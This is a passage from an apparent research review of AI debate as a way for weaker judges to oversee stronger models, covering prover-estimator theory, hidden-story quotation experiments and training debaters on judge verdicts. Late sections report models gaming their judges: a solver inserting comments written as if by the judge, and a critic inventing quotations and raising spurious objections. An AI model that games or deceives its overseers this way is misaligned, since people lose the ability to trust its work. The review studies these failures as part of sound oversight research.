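4. Alice picks one claim and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high, too low or about right.
5. They repeat steps 2 to 4 for that claim, until they reach one that a person can judge.

Alice first earns points if her answer agrees with Bob's estimate. She then earns points for correctly predicting the direction of his errors, with more points at stake each round.

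Suppose Alice makes ten claims, exactly one of which is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob gives each claim a 90% probability and argues that Alice's main answer must be wrong because one of the claims is false. If Alice picks a claim and says Bob's estimate is too low, she gains 0.1 the 90% of the time she is right and loses 0.9 the 10% of the time she is wrong. Her average gain is zero, so she can't expect to benefit from challenging Bob's estimates when she doesn't know which claim is false either.

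Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that this works in general. For any strategy Alice uses, Bob has a strategy that holds her average winnings to roughly what her correct answers earn. The computation Bob needs beyond Alice's is bounded, but the bound grows very quickly with the number of claims per round. With ten claims, it includes a factor of about a billion, so the theorem is useful only when each round has a few claims. The proof also constructs Bob's strategy using the true answers, which nobody has in practice. It therefore shows that a good strategy exists, but training would still have to find one.

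Besides having a true answer, an honest Alice must be able to answer every smaller claim correctly, and her argument must be stable. An argument is stable with a value ρ if changing the probability of every smaller claim by up to some small amount changes the probability of the main claim by at most ρ times that amount. Li and colleagues use the same measure of sensitivity, so ρ is 4 for a two-thirds majority and 10 for a conclusion that needs all ten of its supporting claims.

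Stability matters because Bob might be the dishonest one. Suppose that all ten of Alice's claims are true and she needs every one. Bob can again say that each claim is 90% likely to be true and that exactly one is false. He has then called a true answer false while being only ten percentage points off on each claim. If Alice breaks one of those claims into ten more, he can spread his error over them and be only one point off on each, so catching him earns her very little.

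### How much this solves

The prover-estimator rules therefore stop obfuscated arguments from winning, but equally fragile honest arguments may lose too. Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe this as a limit on usefulness, not safety, because an honest Bob can defeat a false argument whether or not it is stable. Alice can make an argument more stable by supporting each claim with many independent pieces of evidence and taking a majority vote. This creates the one exception to safety, because the guarantee can fail if the evidence only looks independent, and the rules don't check whether it is.

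Barnes praised the technical work but said it should not greatly change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem, and called the paper's title a bit misleading. The objection makes sense because Barnes and Christiano had defined the problem as telling obfuscated arguments apart from fragile honest ones, and a judge could always avoid being fooled by rejecting both.

But the new rules do accept long arguments that can survive some errors, and they leave a dishonest Alice little to gain from obfuscation. How much this helps depends on how many important questions have stable arguments, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave that open. They acknowledge that their rules can fail to settle some questions even when both debaters know the answer.

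Li and colleagues later gave simpler rules that cover the same kinds of problems. Bob either objects that Alice's argument is too sensitive or picks one of her claims at random to examine further. With 99 claims at each level, five levels and a ρ of 4, the full argument has about 9.5 billion claims at the bottom. A single debate has at least a 1 in 1,024 chance of ending at a false claim, so about 3,100 debates are enough to find a false claim 95% of the time.

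Li and colleagues' rules also make honesty the best strategy on every question, whatever the opponent does. This guarantee is stronger than the 2025 result, which holds on average over many questions and in which Bob's best strategy depends on what Alice does.

Li and colleagues also prove that no other rules could do much better without assuming more about human judgement. If debaters and judges can only ask what a person would say about a claim, and the answers follow no known pattern, the number of questions they must ask grows at least as fast as ρ raised to the power of the number of levels. In the example above, that is 4⁵, or 1,024. With ten necessary claims at each level, it would be 10⁵, the same as checking everything.

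A single error can invalidate a mathematical proof, but a computer can check for errors. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest requiring machine-checkable proofs for mathematical claims and using prover-estimator debate for claims that rest on many uncertain pieces of evidence. Neither method suits a legal contract, because only people can judge what a clause means and a single misplaced comma can cost millions. For a text like this, the honest debater may have to go through all of it, as in doubly-efficient debate.

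## Debates about a text the judge cannot read

Since 2022, researchers have given two debaters a short story and asked a judge who hasn't read it to answer a question about it. The judge relies on the debaters' arguments and the passages they quote, so these experiments are the closest text-based equivalent of the pixel games.

### How the experiments work

The questions come from QuALITY, a collection of multiple-choice questions about long texts, mostly science-fiction stories of about 5,000 words. Each question has four answers, and the researchers keep the right one and a tempting wrong one. Each debater defends one of these two. Because the stories are fiction, general knowledge rarely helps the judge.

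Debaters can write whatever they like, but software checks each quotation against the story and marks the ones that match word for word. As with pixels, debaters can therefore choose misleading quotations but can't fake verified ones. A length limit stops them from copying out the whole story. In Michael and colleagues' version, a debater has 750 characters per turn and can use at most 250 of them for quotations, so each round reveals up to about 1.8% of an average story.

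When two equally skilled debaters argue over two answers, the judge is right exactly when the true side wins, so an accuracy of 75% means the true side won three debates in four. The judge might still have been as accurate without the debate.

### Adding written arguments to quotations

In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues hired 14 writers to defend right and wrong answers. Each argument had up to 500 characters and came with one to three quotations. The judges were 194 online workers. Unlike the judges in later studies, they could open the whole story, but only for 90 seconds.

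For about half of the questions, two methods of picking the most tempting wrong answer agreed. On those questions, judges were right 68.0% of the time with the story alone, 73.3% with the story and both sides' quotations, and 71.7% when they also had the arguments. The quotations raised accuracy by about five percentage points, and adding the arguments did not raise it further. Of the 91 judges who answered a survey, 21 had decided to ignore the arguments, some after finding them too misleading.

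The two sides had written their arguments independently, so neither had answered the other. In *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) added a round of counterarguments. They kept the 16 best judges from a pilot group of 32, gave them five minutes per judgement, and let them abstain. The table gives the results when judges had only a weak incentive to abstain. All the judges saw the story and the quotations.

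| | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| First round, without arguments | 74.8% | 17.1% | 8.0% |
| First round, with arguments | 72.8% | 20.4% | 6.8% |
| Second round, without arguments | 74.8% | 17.5% | 7.7% |
| Second round, with arguments and counterarguments | 72.2% | 20.7% | 7.1% |

The true side won more than three times as often as the false side, but it did at least as well when judges saw no arguments. None of the differences between judges with and without arguments was statistically significant.

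One question was about the main concern of an alien ship carrying captives. The right answer was to deliver them unharmed to its masters, and the wrong one was to deliver them unharmed to bounty hunters. The writer defending the wrong answer quoted the ship's warning that its masters would be displeased if the captives arrived damaged, and argued that bounty hunters would want exactly that. The quotation was genuine but fitted both answers. No single quotation can show that a story never mentions bounty hunters, so the false answer was hard to refute in the same way as the claim that a 5 is an 8. But the counterargument included a line from the story in which the ship explained that its masters only wanted to question and examine the humans.

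Parrish and colleagues also reread some of the stories and rated the arguments out of ten. Arguments for right answers scored slightly higher on average than those for wrong answers (7.5 against 7.2), and the gap was wider for counterarguments (7.9 against 7.1). Writers defending a wrong answer were at a strong disadvantage on questions of plain fact, but the two sides were more evenly matched on questions of interpretation, such as the story's mood. Because winning with a wrong answer was harder, it earned writers a larger bonus, which may have reduced the true side's lead by encouraging its opponents to put in more effort.

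### Skilled debaters and a judge who asks questions

Michael and colleagues completely hid the story from the judge and used more experienced debaters. Of their 19 participants, 12 were on New York University's debate team. Judges could question both sides after each round and chose when to end the debate, losing a few points for each extra round.

Judges were right in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies, where a lone adviser defended a randomly assigned answer. The difference was narrowly statistically significant (p = 0.04). Michael and colleagues put the highest achievable accuracy at about 92.5% because some questions were flawed or ambiguous. In 91% of debates, the judge began between 45% and 55% confident in each answer, so nearly all of the true side's lead came from the debate itself.

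Debates were also shorter, averaging 2.7 rounds against 4.0, and revealed 3.5% of the story instead of 5.8%, so judges did better with less of the text. Michael and colleagues suggest that judges can trust a claim more if an opponent could have attacked it but didn't, whereas a lone adviser has to support everything with quotations. But the honest debater may also have quoted passages that a dishonest adviser would have left out, and this experiment can't separate the two explanations.

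The judges' mistakes support the second explanation. In 52% of the consultancies that ended in a wrong verdict, the judge had failed to get key evidence out of a dishonest adviser. In debates that ended in a wrong verdict, the most common problem was that the honest debater hadn't used important evidence from the story, which happened in 46% of them. In 38%, the judge missed a clear argument from the honest side, and in 25% the judge stopped after one round, before either side could answer the other. These percentages overlap because a wrong verdict could have several causes, and they are rough because there were only about two dozen wrong verdicts each in debate and consultancy.

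Dishonest debaters often took longer to write their speeches, which is some evidence that defending a false answer took more work. The researchers showed the judge each pair of speeches only after both were ready, so that the delay wouldn't reveal who was dishonest.

The team also tried GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, as the debater. Judges were right in 78% of its debates and 80% of its consultancies, so having an opponent made no clear difference. GPT-4 was unconvincing when it argued for wrong answers. When it was the lone adviser, judges chose the right answer 87% of the time if it argued for the wrong one, and 74% of the time if it argued for the right one. It also repeated itself often. About 35% of the text it quoted in debates had already appeared earlier in the same debate, compared with 3% for human debaters.

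### Choosing the most persuasive arguments

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan, Hughes and colleagues made model debaters more convincing by having them write up to 16 drafts of each argument. A second model, which couldn't see the story and didn't know which answer was right, picked the draft it found most persuasive. Each debate had three rounds, with at most 150 words per argument.

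The table gives judge accuracy with GPT-4-Turbo, a later version of GPT-4, as the debater or adviser.

| Judge | Question and answers only | One adviser | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |

The results for people with an adviser or a debate come from 953 judgements by 21 judges on 47 questions. Letting the human judges ask questions during the debate made no difference to their accuracy, so the chance to question debaters probably doesn't explain why Michael and colleagues found a benefit from debate when Parrish and colleagues didn't.

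Khan and colleagues also measured the true side's lead by running a tournament between 20 versions of the debaters. They gave each version separate Elo ratings, as used in chess, for defending right and wrong answers. Debaters did better when defending right answers, and the gap was larger for the more persuasive debaters. But when the judge heard from only one adviser, more persuasive advisers made the judge less accurate.

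The models' training may explain part of this lead. Developers had trained them to be helpful and honest, so they may have been worse at defending falsehoods than a system trained only to win would be. Khan and colleagues found that debaters often conceded when they had to defend a wrong answer, and reduced the problem by changing the debaters' instructions and using the most plausible wrong answers.

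### Training debaters against themselves

In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained a debater instead of choosing among its drafts. The debater was a small model, Llama 3 8B, which debated copies of itself. They trained it to favor speeches that raised the judge's confidence in its side. The judge was a version of GPT-4-Turbo they had trained on human verdicts. Neither model saw the right answers during the debate training.

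On 433 new questions, the fully trained debater beat the version from before this training 82.5% of the time. Judge accuracy in debates between two copies of the same model rose by only four percentage points. A smaller gain is natural, since both sides improve and accuracy rises only if the honest side improves more. Arnesen and colleagues report that an earlier attempt to train debaters on stories the judge could not read, described in *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*, produced no significant gain.

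Training lone advisers didn't make judges any more accurate. The fully trained debater quoted 96% more words from the story than it had before, while the trained adviser used 70% fewer quotations, a barely significant change. The adviser also seems to have learned tricks that worked on one particular judge. When Arnesen and colleagues tried a second judge, it ranked the debaters almost exactly as the first had (a correlation of 0.98) but agreed with the first much less about the advisers (0.51).

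### Where the true side's lead came from

Arnesen and colleagues compared debate with three versions of consultancy, which helps show how much refutation contributed:

| What the judge reads | Judge accuracy |
|---|---|
| One adviser, who defends the right answer half the time | 68% |
| An adviser for each answer, read separately, with the judge's two estimates averaged | 72% |
| The same two advisers, read together | 75% |
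| A debate, in which each side can reply to the other | 77% |

Averaging helps because it corrects for a judge who is too trusting. Suppose a judge assigns the right answer an 80% chance after hearing the honest adviser, but only a 30% chance after hearing the dishonest one. The judge believes either adviser, so a judge who hears one at random is right half the time. But the two probabilities average 55%, so a judge who combines them picks the right answer.

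Seven of the nine points between a lone adviser and a debate therefore did not depend on the two sides replying to each other. The other two may have come from quoting, because the debaters had learned to quote more than the advisers had. Arnesen and colleagues also found that judges were just as accurate after one round, when neither side had seen the other's case, as after two.

Khan and colleagues likewise found that extra rounds didn't make model judges more accurate, and the weaker judge, GPT-3.5-Turbo, did markedly worse after the second round. The model that picked the drafts rated the false side's arguments as less convincing in later rounds, so replies may have had some effect, but the verdicts didn't improve.

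Refutation might matter more with better debaters. Michael and colleagues' judges rated how well each side engaged with its opponent's arguments, and human debaters averaged 2.5 out of 5, compared with 1.6 for GPT-4. But 2.5 is still low for experienced debaters. Nobody has compared human debates with and without replies when the judge cannot read the story.

The judge's own sense of plausibility explains little of the lead. Given only the question and the two answers, GPT-4-Turbo was right 48% of the time, no better than guessing, and people were right 60% of the time. More recent models also struggle without the text. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) reports tests in which models judged whether documents supported various claims. Their balanced accuracy, for which guessing gives 50%, was 56.5–58.7% without the document and 77.5–79.5% with it. More capable judges didn't close the gap.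 Plausibility could still matter later in a debate, when the judge has to decide which side's reading of a quotation is more natural.

Better quotations are the most likely reason that debates made judges more accurate in the later studies. Khan and colleagues tested debates in which the debaters could only quote, only argue, or do both. Their GPT-4-Turbo judge was most accurate with quotations alone and least accurate with arguments alone. Adding arguments to the quotations helped the dishonest debater more than the honest one. This fits Parrish and colleagues' finding that quotations helped human judges and arguments didn't. It also helps reconcile the studies, because Parrish and colleagues gave every judge in the second study the quotations and tested what the arguments added, while the later studies compared judges who saw a whole debate with judges who saw no quotations or only one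 side's.

Human judges also seem to have relied on the quotations. Of the 16 who answered a survey during Khan and colleagues' study, 81% said they mostly used quotations to decide. In 67% of the debates that people judged wrongly, the honest debater had chosen quotations poorly, and the story often contained a passage that would have clearly settled the matter. More persuasive debaters used more verified quotations, and longer ones.

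The choice of questions guarantees some of this advantage. The later studies used only QuALITY questions that most readers got wrong with 45 seconds to search the story, but that readers with unlimited time all got right. A careful reader could therefore nearly always find enough in the story to support the right answer. The experiments left out questions where the text misleads careful readers, and on those the dishonest debater might have the better quotations.

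None of the four teams compared debate with randomly chosen quotations, the equivalent of random pixels. A debater who has read the story can quote the passage that settles a question, which random quotations would usually miss. Debate could therefore easily beat random selection even if the opponent added nothing.

### Why the quotations must be verified

Without a check on quotations, a dishonest debater could quote from a made-up story in which the wrong answer is right. Each debater could then call the other's quotations fake, and the judge couldn't tell who was lying. Khan and colleagues therefore limit their conclusions to debates where the debaters can provide verified evidence.

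A judge who can verify quotations must still interpret them. One of Arnesen and colleagues' debates was about whether a family was travelling as missionaries or to make money. One side quoted the grandfather boasting about the hundred million dollars he had made. The other replied that this was a personal grievance and had nothing to do with the reason for the trip. The judge could be sure the grandfather had said it, but had to decide whether it answered the question.

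Verifying quotations helps only if judges use the results. Khan and colleagues told their model judges to trust only verified quotations, but the judges sometimes accepted unverified ones.

Checking quotations word for word is easy when everyone agrees which text matters, but it is less useful for a scientific question that depends on thousands of papers, because a genuine quotation may come from a bad study. Khan and colleagues suggest that debates in other fields could use other kinds of verified evidence, such as experimental data in physics.

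### How often the adviser is wrong

Debate's gain over consultancy depends heavily on the rule that the adviser is wrong half the time. When Michael and colleagues' human advisers defended a wrong answer, the judge was right 60% of the time. The judge was right 74% of the time overall, which implies about 88% with an honest adviser if the two kinds of adviser were equally common. The table gives estimates, based on these figures, for advisers who are wrong less often.

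| How often the adviser is wrong | Judge accuracy, if the judge behaves as before | Accuracy from always believing the adviser |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 74% | 50% |
| 25% | 81% | 75% |
| 14% | 84% | 86% |
| 5% | 87% | 95% |

Judges were right 84% of the time with debate, so a judge could do better by believing whatever the adviser says if the adviser is wrong less than about 16% of the time.

Trusting judges also make consultancy look bad when the adviser's side is assigned at random. Arnesen and colleagues report that the model judge used by Khan and colleagues agreed with the strongest advisers more than 90% of the time. If the adviser is wrong half the time, such a judge accepts wrong advice in at least 40% of cases, even if every disagreement is justified, so it can't be right more than 60% of the time. *Confirmation bias* (2025) likewise attributes the harm done by stronger advisers to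 judges agreeing with them more often. Even after Arnesen and colleagues trained their judge to be less trusting, debate still beat a lone adviser by nine points.

The half-and-half rule makes judge accuracy a measure of how much an adviser gains by defending the right answer, because accuracy equals 50% plus half that gain. Michael and colleagues' human advisers convinced the judge about 88% of the time when right and 40% when wrong, a gain of 48 points, which gives an accuracy of 74%. In their debates, the gain was 68 points (84% against 16%), which gives an accuracy of 84%. The 74% figure is a poor guide to how accurate people would be with an ordinary adviser, but comparing it with the 84% shows that an opponent increased the gain from defending the right answer.

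Fabien Roger argues in *Open consultancy* that letting untrusted systems choose their own answers can work if training makes their answers and justifications as convincing as possible. The quotation experiments don't test this, because the researchers assigned the answers.

### What stronger models might change

The models that debated in these experiments are all several generations old now, and researchers have largely moved to other tasks. Kenton and colleagues used mathematics problems for their 2026 training runs. Carro and colleagues gave their debaters no hidden text, partly because they wanted to test differences in ability. *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (2025) is closer to the original design, because its debaters read an article and its judge sees only the debate. However, its instructions to them don't mention verified quotations.

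The most common cause of wrong verdicts in the debates run by Michael and colleagues and by Khan and colleagues was that the honest debater missed decisive passages. A stronger honest debater should miss fewer of them, but a stronger dishonest debater should be better at finding genuine lines that mislead out of context. The honest debater's improvement had the larger effect in the 2024 experiments, but Arnesen and colleagues point out that Khan and colleagues' trend was already unclear among their strongest debaters, which were at the level of GPT-4.

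## Debates judged by people with prior beliefs and by weaker models

One good quotation can give a judge who hasn't read a story the information they lack, but more evidence may not correct a judge's false belief or help a judge who can't follow the reasoning.

In 2024 experiments by Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, judges were clearly more accurate with a debate than when answering alone if the debaters had a text that the judge couldn't see. This advantage mostly disappeared on mathematics, coding and logic problems that the judge could see in full. Carro and colleagues, reviewing those results in 2026, wrote that debate could even lower accuracy when the judge was much weaker than the debaters or was the same model as them. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues suspected that judging debates was an unfamiliar task for models trained to answer questions directly.

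In several later studies, each judge answered both before and after the debate, which shows whether the debate improved on the judge's initial answer.

### Disputed claims about COVID-19

For *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 34 people with mainstream beliefs about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics. The participants judged 121 claims that experts had checked against journal articles. A typical claim might be that homemade cloth masks block viral aerosols less well than surgical masks.

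Each judge first answered true or false. The judge then questioned either two GPT-4o advisers arguing opposite sides or one adviser arguing a randomly assigned side. After three rounds, the judge answered again. All the advisers had source material to cite. The table gives judge accuracy over 448 sessions of each kind.

| Judges | Before debate | After debate | Before consultancy | After consultancy |
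|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 63.2% | 70.1% | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Mainstream | 64.2% | 71.1% | 63.4% | 55.9% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% | 69.0% | 59.3% | 64.3% |

Debate raised accuracy by about seven percentage points among both mainstream judges and sceptics. The groups differed in how they responded to consultancy, in which a judge hears from a lone adviser. After the sessions, debate therefore led consultancy by 15.2 points among mainstream judges and by 4.7 among sceptics, and the smaller lead was not statistically significant.

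Mainstream judges who started with the right answer switched 61% of the time when an adviser argued for the wrong one, while sceptics switched 39% of the time. When the judge started out wrong and the adviser was right, the rates were similar, at 78% and 72%. The sceptics were therefore harder to mislead and almost as easy to correct. Perhaps people who distrust official accounts also distrust a confident machine, but the study didn't test this. The difference may also be partly due to chance. Debate's advantage over consultancy did not differ significantly between the groups (p = 0.13) in a statistical model that accounted for each person judging several claims.

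Across all of Rahman and colleagues' sessions, a lone adviser convinced the judge about 84% of the time when right and 63% when wrong, a difference of 21 points. In debates, the true side won 70% of the time and the false side 30%, a difference of 40 points. Both differences are well below those in Michael and colleagues' experiment with hidden stories (48 and 68 points, respectively), where debaters could show verified quotations from a text that settled the question. Rahman and colleagues had no condition in which judges read the sources without the arguments, so their results can't separate the effect of the evidence a second adviser brings from the effect of its attacks on the first.

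Debate also left judges with more realistic confidence. The Brier score is the average squared difference between a judge's stated confidence and the outcome, so lower is better. It was 0.231 after debates and 0.335 after consultancy. A judge who always reported 50% confidence would have scored 0.25, better than the judges who heard one adviser.

The final version of *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* adds human judgments of claims about climate change, and reports that debate led consultancy by 4–10% across the two topics. The lead was 10 points on COVID-19 claims, so it was presumably closer to four on climate claims.

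### Science that few people know about

People had strong opinions about COVID-19, but Carro and colleagues' 2026 study used ten scientific and technical topics that most people know little about. These included exascale computing and mirror life, which would be built from mirror images of natural molecules. In each debate, one copy of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for a true statement and another argued for a false one, with three turns each of up to 100 words. Each person judged one debate.

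In one debate about American policy in the 1970s, the true statement was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights, and the false one was that it funded research into them and decided they weren't viable. The honest debater cited Concorde, which entered service in 1976. The dishonest debater replied that a government can't ban something that doesn't really exist. A judge who had never heard of Concorde had no evidence about it except what the debaters said.

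Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% among the 92 people who answered a question before and after reading a debate (p = 0.028). Among the 80 who questioned a lone adviser instead, accuracy went from 51.25% to 48.75%, but average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100. Debate helped most when people started with a false general belief, such as that nobody had ever built a reliable supersonic aircraft. Even then, their accuracy rose only from 20% to 44%.

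The debate group started below 50%, so its accuracy would have risen to about 50% even if everyone had given their second answer by tossing a coin. The direction of the changes is better evidence, because 19 of the 23 people who changed their answer switched to the correct one. If right and wrong judges had been equally likely to switch, we would expect 13 or 14 to do so, and a result of 19 or more would happen only about 1.4% of the time.

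Another 232 people read a debate and answered before discussing it with other judges. Neither of these two groups improved significantly by itself. Across all three groups, accuracy rose from 48.5% to 58.6%, and this 10-point gain is probably a better estimate than the 16-point gain in the first group. The truth therefore had a modest advantage in these debates, compared with Khan and colleagues' debates about hidden stories, where the true side won 88% of the time with human judges.

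A modest advantage grows if several people vote. If three independent judges are each right 58.6% of the time, a majority of them will be right 62.8% of the time. Carro and colleagues grouped people who had read the same debate into threes, and the majority was right 62.5% of the time. Giving more weight to confident judges raised this to 65.3%. Discussion didn't help. People who talked the debate over in small groups were right 63.0% of the time before they talked and 62.2% afterwards.

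The researchers wrote the true and false statements themselves, and no specialists checked them. Some of the apparent mistakes could therefore be disagreements about badly worded statements.

### Why a good judge can lose from a debate

Carro and colleagues had language models judge the same debates. The models started with much higher accuracy than people did, probably because their training data contained most of the answers.

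| Judge | Before debate | After debate | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.93% | 95.96% | No |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.84% | 91.33% | No |
| GPT-4o | 86.36% | 84.85% | No |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.26% | 78.95% | No (p = 0.068) |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.85% | 90.40% | Yes (p = 0.044) |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | Yes |

Consultancy was no better for Claude Sonnet 4, the only one of these judges that the researchers tested with it. The model's accuracy fell from 84.38% to 76.56%, a significant drop.

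If a judge is right 85% of the time before a debate, the debate improves their accuracy only if it is nearly six times as likely to correct a wrong answer as to overturn a right one, because they start with 85 right answers for every 15 wrong ones. For a judge who starts at 50%, the debate only has to be more likely to correct a wrong answer than to overturn a right one.

In debates, Rahman and colleagues' mainstream judges corrected 43% of their wrong answers and abandoned 13% of their right ones, which raised their accuracy by seven points from 64%. A judge who changed answers at the same rates but started at 85% would drop to about 80%, close to what happened to Claude Sonnet 4. At those rates, debate lowers the accuracy of any judge who starts above about 76%.

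Debate can still help a model that starts with high accuracy. GPT-5.2 started at almost the same level as Claude Sonnet 4, and debate removed more than a third of GPT-5.2's errors. Gemma-3-4B, a much smaller model, started with the most errors to fix but ended up no better than guessing.

The researchers also instructed models to hold false beliefs, to imitate people who have them. Under these instructions, Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from 3.5% accuracy before the debate to 20.2% after it, while GPT-5.2 fell from 16.7% to 5.6%. This is weak evidence about belief, because the instructions told the models both to answer from the assigned point of view and to revise it if the debate gave them good reason. The results may mostly reflect how each model resolved that conflict. Rahman and colleagues got an odder result with a similar method. After debates, GPT-4o was right 69.8% of the time when it judged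 as itself, but 78.5% when it imitated their human participants and the debaters knew whom it was imitating.

Carro and colleagues also had panels of models discuss their verdicts. In panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, outnumbered judges who were right gave up the correct answer 25.8% of the time, while outnumbered judges who were wrong adopted it only 17.7% of the time. The researchers suggest this may count against the idea that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. But the judges with false beliefs had been instructed to hold them and may simply have followed their instructions more strictly. In panels of different models, wrong judges changed their answers more often than right ones.

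### What a critic adds when the judge can see everything

Someone training a model on a judge's verdicts needs the judge to label answers correctly. Elasky and colleagues tested whether debate improves those labels. A strong model solved a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle and argued for its solution. In the debates, a second copy of the model acted as critic and could agree or disagree. A weaker model saw the problem, the solution and the arguments, and judged whether the solution was correct.

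This comparison is fairer to consultancy than the ones above because the lone adviser defended its own solution, rather than having to argue for a wrong solution half the time. The table shows how much adding the critic improved the judge's labels. The score, macro-F1, gives equal weight to performance on right and wrong solutions, so a judge can't do well by approving everything.

| Strong model and judge | Strong model solves alone | Judge solves alone | Gain from the critic |
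|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B (code) | 73.7% | 65.2% | 14.0 points |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B (code) | 67.7% | 59.0% | 1.4 points |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B (code) | 65.2% | 52.0% | −0.2 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash (logic) | 62.5% | 12.5% | 14.0 points |
| Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 (logic) | 60.5% | 28.8% | 15.7 points |

The three large gains are statistically significant, though the one for code fell to 7.3 points with simpler instructions. The difference in problem-solving ability doesn't explain which pairs benefited, because it was about nine points in both of the first two pairs and only one of them gained. The critic helped only when it was better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions and the judge checked its objections. In the two pairs that gained nothing, adding a critic made judges check much less of the work themselves.

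Where the critic helped, the share of wrong solutions that judges approved fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, and they rejected about as many right solutions as before. For training, reducing wrong approvals is more useful than reducing wrong rejections, because approving a wrong solution rewards the model for bad reasoning, while rejecting a right one only withholds a reward.

These gains are the best evidence that refutation can help a judge who already has all the information. A critic can attack any program, but can find an input that makes it give the wrong output only if the program is wrong. The judge can work through the example to see whether the objection holds, so an honest critic can offer evidence that a dishonest one can't.

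A single objection was enough to produce the advantage. When Elasky and colleagues removed the later rounds, in which the two sides answered each other, the judge's labels were about as good as with them. Replies also did little to improve verdicts in the debates about hidden stories.

### Debates in which both sides are wrong

Earlier experiments by Elasky and Nakasako had mostly negative results for debate. In one format, two debaters each proposed a solution, and the judge could accept both, one or neither. In another, a critic attacked a single solution. Across 16 comparisons with matching forms of consultancy, debate did worse in 11, about the same in four and better in one. Judges who saw the proposed solutions without any arguments generally did as well as or better than judges who read a debate.

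The worst results came when both debaters were wrong. On programming problems with GPT-5-mini as the debaters and GPT-5-nano as the judge, the judge was right in these cases 62% of the time after advice from two advisers who didn't interact, but only 11% after a debate. Elasky and Nakasako think the judge infers that one debater must be right when two confident opponents answer each other's objections.

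When neither debater has found the truth, each may correctly point out the other's mistake and still help convince the judge of a falsehood. Most debate experiments can't reveal this problem because the researchers give one side the correct answer, so the accuracy figures cover only debates in which someone defends the truth. A critic who can reject a solution without offering another avoids part of the problem.

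Better arguments made judges of debates more accurate on the harder task, logic puzzles with one solver and one critic. Elasky and Nakasako had the GPT-5 debaters write four versions of each speech and use the highest-scoring one. Judge accuracy rose from 72.6% to 80.1% in debates but fell from 78.0% to 75.0% in consultancy. This was the only comparison in which judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy, and it suggests that training the debaters might change the results.

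### Training on the judge's verdicts

Kenton and colleagues' 2026 experiments trained one Gemini model as both solver and critic. The judge was a weaker model that stayed fixed during training and could solve about two thirds of the mathematics problems on its own. In the one-sided version, the solver faced no critic and was rewarded for convincing the judge.

The solver's accuracy on new problems peaked at 72.6% in one-sided training and 74.7% in debate. Training with an answer key, which people wouldn't have for the questions that debate is meant for, reached 77.3%. In one-sided training, the solver's accuracy later fell even as its reward kept rising, because it had found ways to exploit the judge. For example, by 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained comments written as if by the judge. In debate, which adds a critic, accuracy stayed near its peak for much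 longer. Without an answer key, nobody can tell when to stop training, so debate's stability probably matters more than its two-point lead at the peak.

In another test, the researchers instructed the solver to give wrong answers. During training, with or without a critic, the solver went back to solving the problems properly because right answers won more often. Right answers therefore had an advantage with this judge even when no critic attacked the wrong ones. In one-sided training, the solver gradually found tricks that worked without a right answer, and the critic mainly made those tricks less effective.

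The critic didn't become honest. It was instructed to confirm correct solutions, but it received more reward whenever the solver lost, and late in training it rarely conceded. Some of its objections were real, such as a step the solver had skipped, while others were quibbles about the wording of the problem. When the researchers weakened the judge by stopping it from reasoning at length, the critic invented quotations from the solver's work, and the judge often accepted them.

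Letting the solver reply kept the weakened judge's verdicts accurate for longer but made no difference with the normal judge. This is some evidence that refutation matters more when the judge is less capable on its own, although the solver's replies also became more aggressive, with bold type, capital letters and accusations.

Kenton and colleagues think debaters trained this way will exploit the judge by default unless developers restrict the players, as Kenton's team did by limiting the critic's word count. They also report that in a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues, the solver became more accurate while the critic learned to win with spurious objections.

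### A critic rewarded for persuading the judge of the truth

If true arguments are naturally more convincing, a critic that knows the answer should find it easy to bring a judge round to it. Kenton and colleagues tested something close to this. They kept the solver fixed and used the answer key to reward the critic in one of two ways:

- In the first version, the critic had to say whether the solution was right.
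- In the second, it had to get the judge to reach the right verdict, by supporting correct solutions and refuting wrong ones.

The critic learned to recognise right and wrong solutions reasonably well, but it was slow to learn how to convince the judge of the right verdict. Knowing the truth was therefore not enough for the critic to persuade the judge. Kenton and colleagues suggest that the judge may have been too reluctant to change its mind, or too inconsistent for the critic to learn what would persuade it.

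The result counts against a strong version of the claim that judges respond to truth. It doesn't show that lying is easier, because the researchers didn't train a matching critic to convince the judge of the wrong verdict, and that critic might have learned even more slowly. The two versions also used different reward scales, so their learning speeds can't be compared exactly, and the researchers didn't study the critic's arguments in detail.

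The difficulty may arise partly because the judge had to decide whether the final answer was correct, not whether the reasoning was sound. A solution can contain a bad step and still reach the right number, so even after a critic shows the judge a real error, the judge may have to solve the problem to know whether the answer is wrong. With a program, an input on which it fails is enough to show that the program is wrong.

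Models may also learn to trick a judge more easily than they learn mathematics. Models trained on the judge's verdicts earned almost as much reward on new problems as on the ones they had practised, while models trained with an answer key did noticeably worse on new problems. Kenton and colleagues attribute the difference to the judge making the same kinds of mistake on every question, whereas a mathematical skill helps only with certain problems. A debater can therefore reuse one trick to defend many false answers, but usually needs a separate argument for each true one.

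### Whether sincere debaters persuade better

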